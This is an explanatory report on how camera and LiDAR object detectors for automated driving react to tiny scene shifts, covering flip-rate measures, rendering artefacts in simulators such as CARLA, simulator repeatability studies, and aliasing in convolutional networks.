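# How Object Detectors in Automated Driving Respond to Very Small Changes in the Scene

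## Object detectors in automated driving and how unstable outputs are measured

An object detector is a program, usually a neural network, that turns sensor data into a list of objects. Each entry has a box marking the object's location, a class such as "car" or "pedestrian", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Automated vehicles use these lists to decide when to brake and where to steer.

Neural networks that process images have a known weakness in that they can produce different outputs for two pictures that look identical to a person. Azulay and Weiss demonstrated this in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) by moving pictures a single pixel and testing image classifiers, which assign one label to a whole picture. In a vehicle, the same weakness could mean that the detector lists a pedestrian at one position but not when the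 vehicle is a millimetre further along. How often this happens is a separate question from whether it changes how the vehicle drives.

### From camera image to driving decision

When a forward-facing camera captures a frame with a pedestrian at the kerb, the software scales the frame to the network's input size. The network then computes a candidate box and a score for each class at many positions in the image. Most candidates are patches of road with scores near zero, and several may cover the same pedestrian, each slightly offset from the others.

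Two filters reduce the number of boxes. The software discards any box that scores below the detection threshold, and non-maximum suppression deletes a box that overlaps a higher-scoring box too much. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It ranges from 0 for separate boxes to 1 for identical ones. Some recent detectors output a final set of boxes directly, without suppression. In *Albireo*, Taherin, Cano and colleagues (2026) ran two of these on dashcam video, YOLO26x, from a popular family of fast detectors, and RF-DETR, which uses the transformer design better known from language models. Detectors with and without suppression all output boxes, classes and scores.

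The score is not a reliable probability. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) warns that the confidence estimates of neural networks are typically poorly calibrated, so boxes with a score of 0.8 need not be right 80% of the time. Engineers still have to choose a minimum score for keeping a detection, and their choices vary widely. The open-source driving software Autoware keeps camera detections from 0.2 upwards and LiDAR detections from 0.35, according to its *Perception component reference implementation design*. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) uses 0.25, and Taherin and colleagues use 0.5. Whatever the threshold, a small change in score can determine whether an object is kept. With a threshold of 0.5, a pedestrian whose score falls from 0.51 to 0.49 drops off the list.

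A single frame seldom determines what the vehicle does. A tracker matches boxes across successive frames, gives each object an identity and estimates its velocity. A prediction module extrapolates each object's path, and the planner then chooses a path for the vehicle. In Autoware, the tracker publishes tracked objects ten times a second and keeps tracking an object when one detector misses it.

This memory hides some misses but can prolong others. If a simple tracker deletes a track as soon as the detector misses the object, it opens a new, tentative track when the detector finds the object again. It may then wait for several more detections before it reports the object, so one missed frame can leave the object unreported for several. To prevent this, Taherin and colleagues fill the gap with a predicted box for at most two frames in a row. When they tried five or eight, accuracy fell because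 outdated boxes lingered. *COVTrack++* (2026) instead recovers low-scoring boxes that fit an object tracked in the previous frame.

Besides the object list, Autoware sends the planner the laser points that belong to obstacles and a grid map of occupied space. A pedestrian missing from the list may still appear in these other inputs as a solid object.

Some newer systems don't produce an object list. Autoware's *Autonomous driving stack architecture* describes networks that turn camera images directly into a trajectory, with no explicit detector. But Autoware 2.0.0 still uses the modular chain by default, and its optional learned planner also takes tracked objects as input.

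### LiDAR and simulators

Many automated vehicles also carry LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances and returns a point cloud, the set of 3D points where its beams hit a surface. LiDAR works in poor light and can scan all the way around the vehicle. A LiDAR detector draws its boxes in three dimensions but assigns classes and scores in the same way, so a small change in score can still make a detection appear or disappear at the threshold. A millimetre is small compared with the sensor's own error. *Evaluating the Robustness of LiDAR-based 3D Obstacles Detection* (2024) cites manufacturers' range accuracy figures for two common scanners, 3 cm for the Ouster OS2 and 5 cm for the Velodyne HDL-64E.

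A driving simulator comes close to letting a researcher move a pedestrian by exactly one millimetre while the light, the traffic and the camera stay constant, which is impossible on a real street. The best-known open-source simulator is CARLA (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, *CARLA*, 2017), which was built on a game engine for developing and testing automated driving. *CARJAN* (2025) explains that a server renders the images and computes the physics, while a researcher's Python program places and controls the road users. CARLA simulates both cameras and LiDAR. A researcher can freeze a scene, meaning one instant of a traffic situation, and vary a single coordinate. A researcher can also run a whole scenario, meaning the course of the situation over time, as a closed-loop test. In such a test, the vehicle's actions change what its sensors receive next.

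### Brittleness, and three kinds of change

Abrecht and colleagues call a network brittle if its prediction can change greatly when the input is altered but its "local semantics", roughly what is where in the picture, stay the same. In one of their examples, a network detects a person after a guitar is pasted over a photograph of a monkey. Their definition covers changes caused by weather, lighting, sensor noise and deliberate attacks. It also covers a case much closer to the millimetre question, in which the frames of a short video barely differ, yet the network detects an object only sporadically or gives it widely varying scores. Volatility is the narrower term for this last case, and it means large or frequent changes in a detector's output across inputs that differ very little.

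Results about one kind of change do not carry over to another, and the terms used in the literature make the kinds easy to confuse. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, separated three kinds of change for image classifiers, each with its own test. In what follows, x is an image, y is its correct label and f(x) is the label the network predicts.

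- A small perturbation, such as a one-pixel shift ε, leaves the image looking the same. The test is how often f(ε(x)) = f(x), that is, how often the answer stays what it was.
- A corruption c, such as fog, visibly degrades the image. The test is how often f(c(x)) = y, that is, how often the answer is still correct.
- An adversarial change δ is one that somebody has searched for because it fools this particular network. The test is the accuracy under the worst δ below some size limit.

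Only the test for small perturbations compares the network's outputs with each other rather than with the ground truth, so a network that makes the same errors every time gets a perfect score.

*Lost in Fog* (2026) tested complete driving models, rather than detectors, in simulated dense fog with about 100 m of visibility. A human driver would also see less in that fog, so a failure there is not evidence of how a system responds to millimetre-scale changes. The word "sensitivity" needs the same caution. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) uses it to mean disagreement among several models under bad weather and occlusion, for example when a person partly blocks a stop sign.

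### What average precision leaves out

Researchers normally grade detectors by average precision (AP). A predicted box counts as correct if it has the right class and overlaps the true box enough, commonly with an IoU of at least 0.5. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. To compute AP, researchers sort all the predicted boxes in the dataset by score and plot precision against recall as they go down the list. AP is the area under that curve, and mean average precision (mAP) is its average over classes.

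It is a sensible measure of accuracy, but it can hide volatility almost completely. *Why Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Tung, Goel and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from real video, using two frames taken 0.03 seconds apart. The detector finds three of the four people in each frame, so its accuracy is the same, but it misses a woman in one frame and a man in the other.

Suppose the same ten pedestrians stand in each of 100 nearly identical images. Detector A finds the same nine in every image and never finds the tenth. Detector B misses each pedestrian in a random tenth of the images. Both have a recall of 90%, and if their false alarms are similar, their AP could be about the same. But A's output never changes, while B gains or loses any given pedestrian between neighbouring images 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1).

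B is not obviously worse than A. A never detects one of the ten pedestrians, and no tracker can correct that. If B's misses were independent, it would miss the same person in three given consecutive images only once in a thousand times, though in real video the misses may well not be independent. Tung and colleagues prefer the consistent fault because engineers can investigate it more easily. That is a good argument about debugging, but it doesn't help the pedestrian A always misses.

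AP also does not account for the detection threshold, since it depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a pedestrian's score swings between 0.45 and 0.55. If few false alarms have scores in that range, the swing barely changes AP, but a vehicle with a threshold of 0.5 repeatedly loses and regains the pedestrian. The popular test sets consist mostly of photographs that look nothing like one another, so they contain no neighbouring inputs to compare.

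Manfredi and Wang (2020), in *Shift Equivariance in Object Detection*, used AP to measure some of this instability. They shifted each test photograph by at most one pixel horizontally and vertically, then searched for the combinations of shifts that gave the best and worst AP over the whole dataset. With a required IoU of 0.5, the detector RetinaNet scored 56.7 on the unshifted photographs. It scored 53.9 with the worst shifts and 59.0 with the best, so the unshifted score is near the middle of the range, as an average would be.

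AP is sensitive to small errors in box position, though it can fail to reflect intermittent detection of a pedestrian. Borji (2022), in *Sensitivity of Average Precision to Bounding Box Perturbations*, kept the images unchanged and moved the predicted boxes by one pixel. The mAP of a model fell by 8.4%, and by 23.1% for small objects. A fall in AP after a small shift therefore does not establish that the detector lost any objects.

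### Three measures of volatility

Measuring volatility directly means following one object through a series of neighbouring inputs, for instance as a simulator moves it along a line. Each input needs one score for that object. A workable rule is to use the highest score among boxes of the right class that have an IoU of at least 0.5 with the true box, or zero if there are none. Three quantities then describe the series.

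The flip rate is the share of pairs of neighbouring inputs in which the object is above the detection threshold in one input and below it in the other. The measure comes from Hendrycks and Dietterich, who counted how often a classifier's label changed from one frame to the next while, for example, a picture slid sideways one pixel at a time. They called this share the "flip probability" and used "flip rate" for the share divided by that of an older network, AlexNet. In this report, "flip rate" means the share itself, without that division. For video, Tung and colleagues use a related measure that averages over all the objects two frames have in common.

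The score range is the highest score within a neighbourhood minus the lowest. Manfredi and Wang note that researchers had already used it for classifiers and that it also works for single objects.

The score change per unit of displacement is the absolute difference between neighbouring scores divided by the distance between their positions, averaged over the series. Azulay and Weiss measured the equivalent for a one-pixel change and also counted changed labels. They used both measures because a label can change when two classes are almost tied, even if the scores hardly change.

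The following numbers are invented. A pedestrian moves sideways in steps of 1 mm, and the detection threshold is 0.5.

| Position (mm) | Score | Detected | Change from previous score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | yes | – |
| 1 | 0.48 | no | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.55 | yes | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.51 | yes | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.44 | no | 0.07 |
| 5 | 0.58 | yes | 0.14 |
| 6 | 0.60 | yes | 0.02 |

The detector finds the pedestrian in 5 of 7 positions. The result flips in 4 of 6 neighbouring pairs, a flip rate of 67%. The range of the scores is 0.62 − 0.44 = 0.18. The sizes of the six score changes add up to 0.48, so the score changes by 0.08 per millimetre on average and by 0.14 at the steepest steps.

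At a threshold of 0.35, which Autoware uses for its LiDAR detector, the pedestrian is detected at all seven positions and the flip rate drops to zero. At 0.7, the value in Tung and colleagues' experiments, the flip rate is also zero, because the detector never reports the pedestrian. A flip rate should therefore be reported with the threshold and the share of positions with a detection. The range and the score change do not depend on the threshold, so the range is 0.18 in both cases. They are hard to compare between detectors, though, since a range of 0.18 may not mean the same thing for two networks. Hendrycks and Dietterich left raw class probabilities out of their benchmark for this reason.

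The spacing between test positions matters just as much. Testing the same pedestrian only every 3 mm would give scores of 0.62, 0.51 and 0.60. All three are above 0.5, so the flip rate would be zero, the range would be 0.11, and the two misses would not appear in the results.

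## How a millimetre in the scene changes the camera image

How far an object's image moves when the object moves by a millimetre depends on the distance and the lens. In the pinhole model of a camera, light from each point in the scene travels in a straight line through one small hole onto the sensor. A point X metres to the side of the camera's axis and Z metres ahead of it lands at

u = fX / Z

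pixels from the centre of the image, where f is the focal length in pixels. Take f = 1,200 and a pedestrian 20 m away. A sideways step of 1 mm moves the pedestrian's image by 1,200 × 0.001 / 20 = 0.06 pixel, so one whole pixel corresponds to about 17 mm.

Movement towards the camera has a much smaller effect. At 20 m, a pedestrian 1.7 m tall is 1,200 × 1.7 / 20 = 102 pixels high, and moving 1 mm closer adds about 0.005 pixels to that height.

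A focal length of 1,200 pixels is realistic. *Neural Network Generalization* (Liu, Lian and colleagues, 2019) describes the camera used for KITTI, a widely used set of real driving images, as having 4.65 µm pixels and a 4 to 8 mm lens. On that sensor, 1,200 pixels is 5.6 mm, which is within the lens's range. Simulated cameras are often coarser. The default camera in CARLA's *Cameras and sensors* is 800 pixels wide with a 90° field of view, so its focal length is only 400 pixels.

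| Distance | Shift per mm, f = 1,200 | One pixel equals | Shift per mm, f = 400 | One pixel equals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 0.24 pixel | 4 mm | 0.08 pixel | 12.5 mm |
| 20 m | 0.06 pixel | 17 mm | 0.02 pixel | 50 mm |
| 50 m | 0.024 pixel | 42 mm | 0.008 pixel | 125 mm |

If the software shrinks the frame before passing it to the detector, the shifts shrink in proportion.

These movements are tiny by the standards of traffic. A car at 50 km/h travels about 460 mm between frames of a camera that takes 30 a second, enough for the pedestrian's image to grow by more than two pixels. The car moves more than a millimetre even while the shutter is open. A comment in CARLA's *SceneCaptureSensor.cpp*, the 2026 source code for its simulated cameras, gives a vehicle camera's exposure time as about 0.1 ms by day and up to about 20 ms at night. At 50 km/h, the car travels about 1.4 mm during the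 daytime exposure and up to about 280 mm during the night one.

Except at a crawl, a vehicle never receives two frames taken a millimetre apart. Testing such small steps is still useful because it shows how finely the positions where the detector finds the pedestrian are mixed with those where it doesn't. If the two alternate every few millimetres, whether the detector finds the pedestrian in a given frame is practically a matter of luck.

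### What a renderer does with a fraction of a pixel

A simulator draws an image by computing a colour for every pixel from a list of 3D surfaces. The method that needs the least computation checks one point per pixel, usually the centre. If the pedestrian covers that point, the whole pixel takes the colour of the pedestrian's coat; otherwise it takes the background colour. UNIGINE's *Temporal Anti-Aliasing (TAA)*, a manual page for a commercial 3D engine, illustrates the problem with a small sphere that is drawn as a square.

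With one sample per pixel, a shift of 0.06 pixel leaves most edge pixels unchanged and flips a few from pedestrian to background or the reverse. The pedestrian is 102 pixel rows high, so the left and right sides of the outline cross about 204 pixels. The outline has a 6% chance of passing the centre of each one, so about 12 pixels flip. If the coat has a brightness of 40 and the wall behind it 200, on the usual 0 to 255 scale, each flipped pixel changes by 160 levels.

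Taking several samples per pixel and averaging them spreads the same total change over more pixels:

| Method | Edge pixels that change | Change in each |
|---|---|---|
| One sample per pixel | about 12 | 160 levels |
| Four samples per pixel | about 49 | 40 levels |
| Exact average over the pixel's area | about 204 | 10 levels |

These figures assume an irregular outline. The edge of a perfectly upright signpost crosses all its pixel centres at once, so with one sample per pixel its image might stay the same for 16 steps of 1 mm and then jump sideways by a full pixel on the next. LiDAR behaves similarly, because a beam near the edge of an object either hits it or misses.

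The coat's pattern also moves inside the outline. Its colours come from a texture, a flat image wrapped around the 3D model. The changes are small because renderers normally blend neighbouring texture pixels instead of picking the nearest one. Where a fold in the coat gets brighter by 20 levels from one pixel to the next, a shift of 0.06 pixel changes the brightness by about one level.

Shadows can change less smoothly. Game engines commonly compute them by rendering the scene from the light's position onto a grid of limited resolution, so a 1 mm movement may leave a shadow's edge where it was or shift it by a whole grid cell. The pixels that change may be on the road, outside the pedestrian's bounding box.

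Saving the image as a JPEG can change it further. JPEG compression divides an image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of wave patterns and rounds the strengths of those patterns. The rounding may erase a one-level change in a pixel, or it may move a pattern's strength to the next step and alter the whole block. PNG keeps every pixel unchanged, so it is the better format for an experiment with millimetre changes. Among the real datasets, Liu and colleagues list KITTI and Cityscapes as PNG and Berkeley's BDD as JPEG.

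### Traces of earlier frames

Many engines get several samples per pixel with little extra computation by reusing samples from previous frames. *Temporal Anti-aliasing*, from the manual of the open-source engine O3DE, explains that the renderer samples a different point within each pixel in every frame and combines the result with earlier samples. UNIGINE's example needs five to seven frames to produce a smooth picture. This works well while nothing moves, but if a researcher moves the pedestrian and saves the next frame, the image is a blend of the old position and the new one.

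Users of Nvidia's simulation tools have seen traces of earlier frames in their images after larger movements. In the forum thread *Blurry Camera Images*, one user posted a picture with a yellow ghost where an object had been before the program moved it, and the suggested remedy was to render extra frames before saving. In another thread, mason.mcgough found silhouettes from other frames in synthetic images. The reply attributed them to DLSS, Nvidia's upscaling method, which keeps data from previous frames, and recommended a different anti-aliasing method, FXAA. After a 1 mm step, the ghost would be only 0.06 pixel out of place, too little for anyone to see, but the image would still depend on the order in which the researcher tried the positions.

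A user in a third thread, *Camera images are always delayed 2 rendering frames*, reported that each image showed the scene as it had been two frames earlier. If the scene changed in 1 mm steps with one frame per step, this delay would match every confidence score to a position 2 mm from the correct one.

Lighting and exposure also build up over time. LychSim's *Camera Lit Capture Parameters*, the documentation of a simulator based on Unreal Engine 5, warns that a camera's first image has noisy indirect light, jagged edges and an exposure that hasn't settled. The remedy is to render and discard some warm-up frames. Rendering 20 of them made a capture take 44% longer on one graphics card. An optional setting turns off temporal anti-aliasing, motion blur and depth of field.

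CARLA's camera code keeps the same kind of rendering history, and according to a comment in the code, a new camera takes seconds to adapt its exposure if left alone. An exposure drift of 1% would change every pixel of a wall of brightness 200 by two levels, a far larger total change than a dozen flipped pixels at the edge of a coat. The simplest solution is to set a fixed exposure manually. *CosFly* (2026), a dataset of simulated drone flights, did this and also disabled motion blur.

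### Blur and noise in a real camera

A real pixel collects light over its whole surface, in effect averaging a huge number of samples, and the lens blurs the image before it reaches the sensor. Liu and colleagues simulated a wide-angle lens that blurs a point of light into a spot about 1.5 µm wide, roughly a third of a KITTI pixel. By comparison, a 1 mm movement at 20 m shifts the image on KITTI's sensor by only 0.28 µm.

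A blurred edge moves as far as a sharp one, so the blur doesn't cancel this shift, but it does make the change gradual. As the pedestrian moves 17 mm, an edge pixel changes smoothly from the wall's colour to the coat's, whereas a renderer with one sample per pixel switches it in a single step.

Because of noise, two real photographs of a motionless pedestrian differ almost everywhere. The amount of light reaching each pixel varies randomly, so a pixel that collects 10,000 electrons on average varies by about 100 (the square root of 10,000) between exposures. That is 1%, or two levels at a brightness of 200. The ten-level change at the edge between coat and wall stands out against this noise, but the one-level change in a fold of the coat does not. A frozen simulated scene has no such noise unless the researcher adds it.

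### The repeat-render control

In a simulator, too, two images of the same scene may differ for reasons unrelated to the pedestrian's position. Any experiment that moves the pedestrian by a millimetre therefore needs a control in which the researcher renders the unchanged scene many times and runs the detector on every image. The flip rate among these repeats is the baseline, and only flips in excess of it can be attributed to the movement.

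The repeats serve as control images, so they need the same treatment as the test images. They need the same warm-up frames, and the pedestrian must be moved away and back before each capture. Otherwise, any effects of moving the pedestrian would appear only in the test images.

The detector needs its own control, which is to run it repeatedly on one saved image. Graphics processors may add long lists of numbers in a different order each time, and rounding makes the sum depend on the order. *Detectable by Design* (2026) reports this effect in a network that picks out key points on 3D shapes. Two runs with the same random seed differed by less than 0.0003, but this occasionally reversed a decision in non-maximum suppression. Of the 1,024 key points per shape, 0.1% changed on average and 2% in the worst case. Many object detectors have the same kind of suppression step, though they apply it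 to boxes rather than points.

### How repeatable driving simulators are

Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021), in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, measured how closely repeated runs in CARLA match. In version 0.9.6, they ran six scenarios at a T-junction 1,000 times each without changing anything, with cars and pedestrians following fixed paths. They logged each road user's position every 0.1 seconds and used the largest standard deviation of any road user's position at any moment as their measure. They also varied the computer's load, up to about 95%.

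| Scenario | All runs | Load up to 75%, before any collision |
|---|---|---|
| Two cars, no collision | 3 cm | 7 mm |
| Two cars, collision | 31 cm | 9.8 mm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, no collision | 7 cm | 0.5 mm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, collision | 59 cm | practically zero |
| Two pedestrians, with or without a collision | practically zero | practically zero |

Chance and colleagues set a tolerance of 1 cm, which is sensible for telling a collision from a near miss, and the restricted runs meet it. That is ten times too coarse for studying millimetre changes. In a scenario with two moving cars, the simulator itself introduced perturbations of several millimetres. A frozen scene avoids that problem but not problems in rendering, which the study did not measure because it logged positions and did not compare pixels.

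The deviations can also be rare. In a preliminary test, 997 of 1,000 runs were practically identical and three were off by more than 10 cm. At that rate, 100 runs would have a 74% chance of showing no such deviation, so Chance and colleagues report the maximum deviation rather than the average.

They argue that rounding errors alone do not cause the spread, because the same calculation done in the same order gives the same error every time. The order can change when many processes compete for the computer, and giving the simulator priority did reduce the spread at 75% load. The engine's own options for more deterministic behaviour made no significant difference.

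Variation of this kind can change the result of a driving test. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025), in *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, looked for "flaky" tests, which can pass or fail when neither the test nor the driving system has changed. They cut 25 long routes from a standard CARLA benchmark into 128 scenarios of about five minutes and ran the TransFuser++ driving network ten times on each in CARLA 0.9.10.1. For each run, they counted eight kinds of infraction, such as collisions and running a red light. The counts varied across the ten runs in 40 of the 128 scenarios (31.3%).

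In one of these scenarios, the car met another at a four-way stop. In one run it got through safely, in another it hit the other car, in a third neither car could move, and in a fourth it tried to force its way out of the deadlock and collided repeatedly. Osikowicz and colleagues suspect that slight differences in the positions of the surrounding cars caused these different outcomes. Collisions with other vehicles were the least repeatable infraction, while the number of collisions with pedestrians never varied.

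The 31.3% should be read with care because a scenario counts as flaky even if the car fails both times, for example with one collision in the first run and two in the second. The worst case, with five different outcomes, came from a software bug. The car drove through a street barrier in every run, and CARLA reported anywhere from zero to five collisions. Osikowicz and colleagues ruled out the driving network as a source of variation because its weights were frozen. Frozen weights don't guarantee identical arithmetic on a graphics processor, so a test on saved sensor data would have been more convincing.

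They ran the same kind of test in MetaDrive, a lighter simulator, with 200 scenarios and ten runs of each. None was flaky, and every vehicle followed exactly the same path each time. This shows that a driving simulator can be fully repeatable, but the results from the two simulators aren't directly comparable. The MetaDrive tests used a different and much simpler driving network, which took distance readings instead of camera images, and the scenarios had no pedestrians.

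Versions of CARLA released after those used in these two studies may be more repeatable. CARLA (2020) introduced a deterministic mode for background traffic in version 0.9.11, and *CARLA 0.9.12 Release* (corkyw10, 2021) announced "full physics determinism in synchronous mode". However, repeatable physics does not guarantee repeatable images. Synchronous mode, in which the simulator waits for the researcher's program before each step, is also not the default, according to CARLA's *Synchrony and time-step*.

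The amount of variation depends heavily on the set-up. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) found that 1% to 5% of tests were flaky, depending on the definition of failure. *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026) repeated the same simulation 30 times and got varying results even without sensor noise. The main causes were programs running out of step with one another and a solver in the vehicle's motion controller, rather than rendering.

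Averaging hides most of this variation. In *VLG-Drive* (2026), run-to-run noise moved a driving system's mean score over 420 scenarios by less than one point, which is reassuring for ranking systems but reveals little about any single scenario. Another common response is to discard flaky tests, as the 2022 study did. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) found very few other remedies in the literature. Discarding flaky tests is a poor choice for research on volatility, because it removes scenarios in which the detector is close to its threshold, and those are the ones whose results change from run to run.

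### Is the volatility an artefact of rendering?

An experiment can pass the repeat-render control, with identical images of the unchanged scene, and still show the detection coming and going as the pedestrian moves in 1 mm steps. A deterministic renderer draws the same jagged edge every time it renders the same scene, so passing the control doesn't rule out the objection that jagged edges and jumping shadows cause the changes in detection, and that a real camera would never produce them.

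The objection has some merit. A dozen pixels changing by 160 levels is a different input from 200 pixels changing by ten, even if the total change is about the same, and a detector trained on photographs may never have seen the first kind. The choice of 3D models also matters. When *Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation* (2026) replaced the simulated people in its test scenes with other models, also upright, the detector's recall rose by about 17 percentage points. An unrealistic pedestrian may score close to the detection threshold, so that a small change more easily flips the result between detected and missed. Liu and colleagues left pedestrians out of their results because their human models were less realistic than their car models.

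But some of the volatility in simulation likely comes from the detector rather than the rendering, because similar instability appears with real images. Azulay and Weiss, and later Manfredi and Wang, found unstable outputs after shifting ordinary photographs by a single pixel. *Why is the video analytics accuracy fluctuating* (2022) found that detections vary noticeably between consecutive frames of real video. In *A Dataset for Developing and Benchmarking Active Vision* (2017), which used real images, even the smallest camera movement changed the detection scores, although the distances it discusses are 10 to 30 cm. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* reports similar patterns of failure in CARLA and on a real road, but the change it tested was large: a person partly blocking a stop sign. None of these studies measures the detector's share of the volatility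 at a step of 1 mm.

Rendering the same positions a second time would test that. The scene, the 3D models and the 1 mm steps stay the same, but each image is made with a ray tracer or with very many samples per pixel, and without data from earlier frames. A realistic lens blur is then applied. Sensor noise should be added last, with the same pattern at every position so that it doesn't cause flips. If the flip rate falls to the level of the repeats, the original volatility came from the renderer. If it hardly changes, jagged edges and data left over from earlier frames were not the cause.

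The better rendering would not rule out an effect of the 3D models, because both sets of images use the same ones. To rule that out, the researcher would need a real camera, constant light and a mannequin on a motorised rail, and would have to take many photographs at each position to separate the effect of the step from the noise.

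## Why detectors amplify small shifts

An ideal object detector would be shift-equivariant, meaning that shifting the input image would shift the output boxes by the same amount and change nothing else. Real detectors fall short of this because the network discards most image positions as it computes, and the filters applied to its output turn gradual changes in scores or boxes into abrupt ones.

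Experiments show that a detector's output depends on where an object falls on the network's internal grid. Nearly all the evidence comes from shifting whole photographs by one pixel or more. One pixel corresponds to about 17 mm for a pedestrian 20 m away (at a focal length of 1,200 pixels), so the experiments don't test movements of a few millimetres at that distance. Shifting a photograph also moves the background with the pedestrian, whereas the background stays still when a real pedestrian moves.

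### Aliasing in strided layers

Most image networks are convolutional. Each layer slides small filters across its input and records how strongly each filter responds at every position. This operation is shift-equivariant, meaning that if a pedestrian moves three pixels to the right, the pattern of responses does too. This no longer holds for every shift when a layer moves its filters in steps of two (a "stride" of two), which halves the width and height of the result. Networks do this repeatedly because it saves computation and lets later layers cover a larger part of the picture.

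Zou, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Delving Deeper into Anti-aliasing in ConvNets*, illustrate the damage with a row of twelve values. Max-pooling with a stride of two cuts the row into pairs and keeps the larger value of each pair:

- 00 11 00 11 00 11 becomes 010101
- 01 10 01 10 01 10 becomes 111111

The second row is the first row shifted by one place. After pooling, one is striped and the other is solid, and no later layer can recover the information that pooling removed.

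Detectors amplify small shifts because they violate the sampling theorem, under which the sampling rate must be at least twice a pattern's highest frequency to preserve the pattern. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, split max-pooling into two operations to show where the violation happens. The layer first takes the maximum at every position, which is harmless, and then drops every other result, which causes the violation.

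For the row above, taking the maximum at every place gives 011101110111, if the row wraps around at its ends. These values average 0.75, and one component of the pattern alternates between 0.25 below that average and 0.25 above it. Keeping every other place catches either only the lows of this component, so the kept values average 0.5, or only the highs, so they average 1. The alternation then looks like a change in overall level, an effect called aliasing.

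A network with five such halvings has a total stride of 32 pixels. Azulay and Weiss quote a 1992 result that such a system is exactly invariant to a shift only if the shift is a multiple of every subsampling factor. They therefore expected InceptionResNetV2, a classifier with a total subsampling factor of 60, to be exactly invariant to only a tiny fraction of shifts. If the shift must be a multiple of 60 both horizontally and vertically, that fraction is one in 3,600 whole-pixel shifts.

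Zhang confirmed the pattern inside VGG, an older classifier, using pictures of 32 × 32 pixels. The network preserved every whole-pixel shift up to the first strided layer, but only shifts by an even number of pixels after it. Each further strided layer doubled the interval between preserved shifts. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) found that accuracy rose and fell in a corresponding pattern as handwritten digits were shifted. When a pedestrian's image moves by 0.06 pixel at a time, practically every step falls between the preserved shifts.

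### The blur remedy

The standard solution is to blur a signal before sampling it. Zhang added the blur inside max-pooling, after the layer takes the maximum and before it drops every other value. In one version, the blur replaces each value with a weighted average of itself and its two neighbours, giving the value itself twice the weight of each neighbour.

| Method | Original row | Row shifted by one place |
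|---|---|---|
| Ordinary max-pooling | 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| With blur | 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 |

The blur removes the alternating component, so both rows now average 0.75. They still differ because another component, which repeats every four places, is at the sampling limit.

Zhang measured how often a classifier gave the same label to two shifted versions of a picture from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For the network ResNet50, three increasingly strong blurs raised this consistency by 0.8, 1.7 and 2.1 percentage points, while doubling the number of layers raised it by only 0.6 points. The blurs also raised accuracy by 0.7 to 0.9 points, which surprised Zhang because blurring discards detail.

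Zou and colleagues objected to using the same blur everywhere, because a blur strong enough for fine texture smears the outlines of objects. Their version adds a small layer that predicts a separate blur for each position and group of features, so it blurs busy regions more than clean edges.

### What nonlinear layers undo

Blurring would be enough if every operation in the network were linear. But after a convolution, networks normally apply a nonlinear step, most often ReLU, which sets all negative values to zero. A learned offset determines where this cut-off falls. Azulay and Weiss show what happens to a single bright point and a copy of it shifted by one place:

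| Step | Original | Shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| After blurring | 0, 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0 | 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0, 0 |
| After keeping every other value | 0, 4, 4, 0 | 1, 6, 1, 0 |
| After ReLU with a cut-off at 5 | nothing remains | one value remains |

Both sampled rows add up to 8, so the blur works as intended until the last step. The cut-off then removes the feature entirely in one case and keeps it in the other.

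Azulay and Weiss attributed the problem to the fine detail that a sharp cut-off creates, which the sampling grid is too coarse to represent. In *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, Chaman and Dokmanic (2020) proved that this can't be the full explanation. Squaring the values also creates fine detail, yet with an ideal blur the sum of the results stays the same after a shift. They attributed the problem to the cut-off itself, because two nearly identical signals cross it at slightly different places, so it keeps different values from each.

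*Alias-Free Convnets* (Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry, 2023) replaces ReLU with polynomial functions and improves the blurring. Its design covers shifts by fractions of a pixel, which is how far a pedestrian who moves by a millimetre shifts in the image. However, the network is a classifier, and a detector also has to report where the object is.

How much instability remains after ordinary blurring depends on the picture. Azulay and Weiss shifted 1,000 photographs by one pixel. Three standard networks changed their label 6% to 7% of the time when the photographs were cropped like those used in training. The same networks changed their label 18% to 20% of the time, and others up to 30%, when the photographs were shrunk to 100 pixels and placed on a black background. Networks with Zhang's blur still changed their label about 15% of the time when the shrunken pictures had an unfamiliar size.

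All these networks were trained on randomly shifted crops, but this solved the problem only for familiar pictures. The rate of changed labels approached zero for photographs that closely resembled the training set and 30% for the least typical ones, even without shrinking. If detectors behave in the same way, they would detect a pedestrian in an unusual posture or at an unusual size less consistently than one standing in plain view.

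### Testing the cause by changing the strides

Deeper layers differ from early ones in many ways besides stride, so the correlation with stride doesn't prove that stride is the cause. The cleanest test is to remove the strides. When Azulay and Weiss did this in a classifier for small pictures, it became fully invariant to shifts, even for picture sizes it had not been trained on. Removing the strides takes too much computation for large images, because every layer then has to process the full resolution.

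Glitzner, Neudeck and Härtinger (2022), in *Shift Variance in Scene Text Detection*, changed the downsampling in a detector that finds written words in photographs. They first trained the network on images of a white × on a black background, with the × placed at every fourth pixel. When they then moved the × one pixel at a time, the strongest output response varied between 0.4 and 1.0, repeating every four pixels. Adding a blur before each strided layer reduced this variation, and replacing the strided convolutions with average pooling followed by ordinary convolutions removed most of it.

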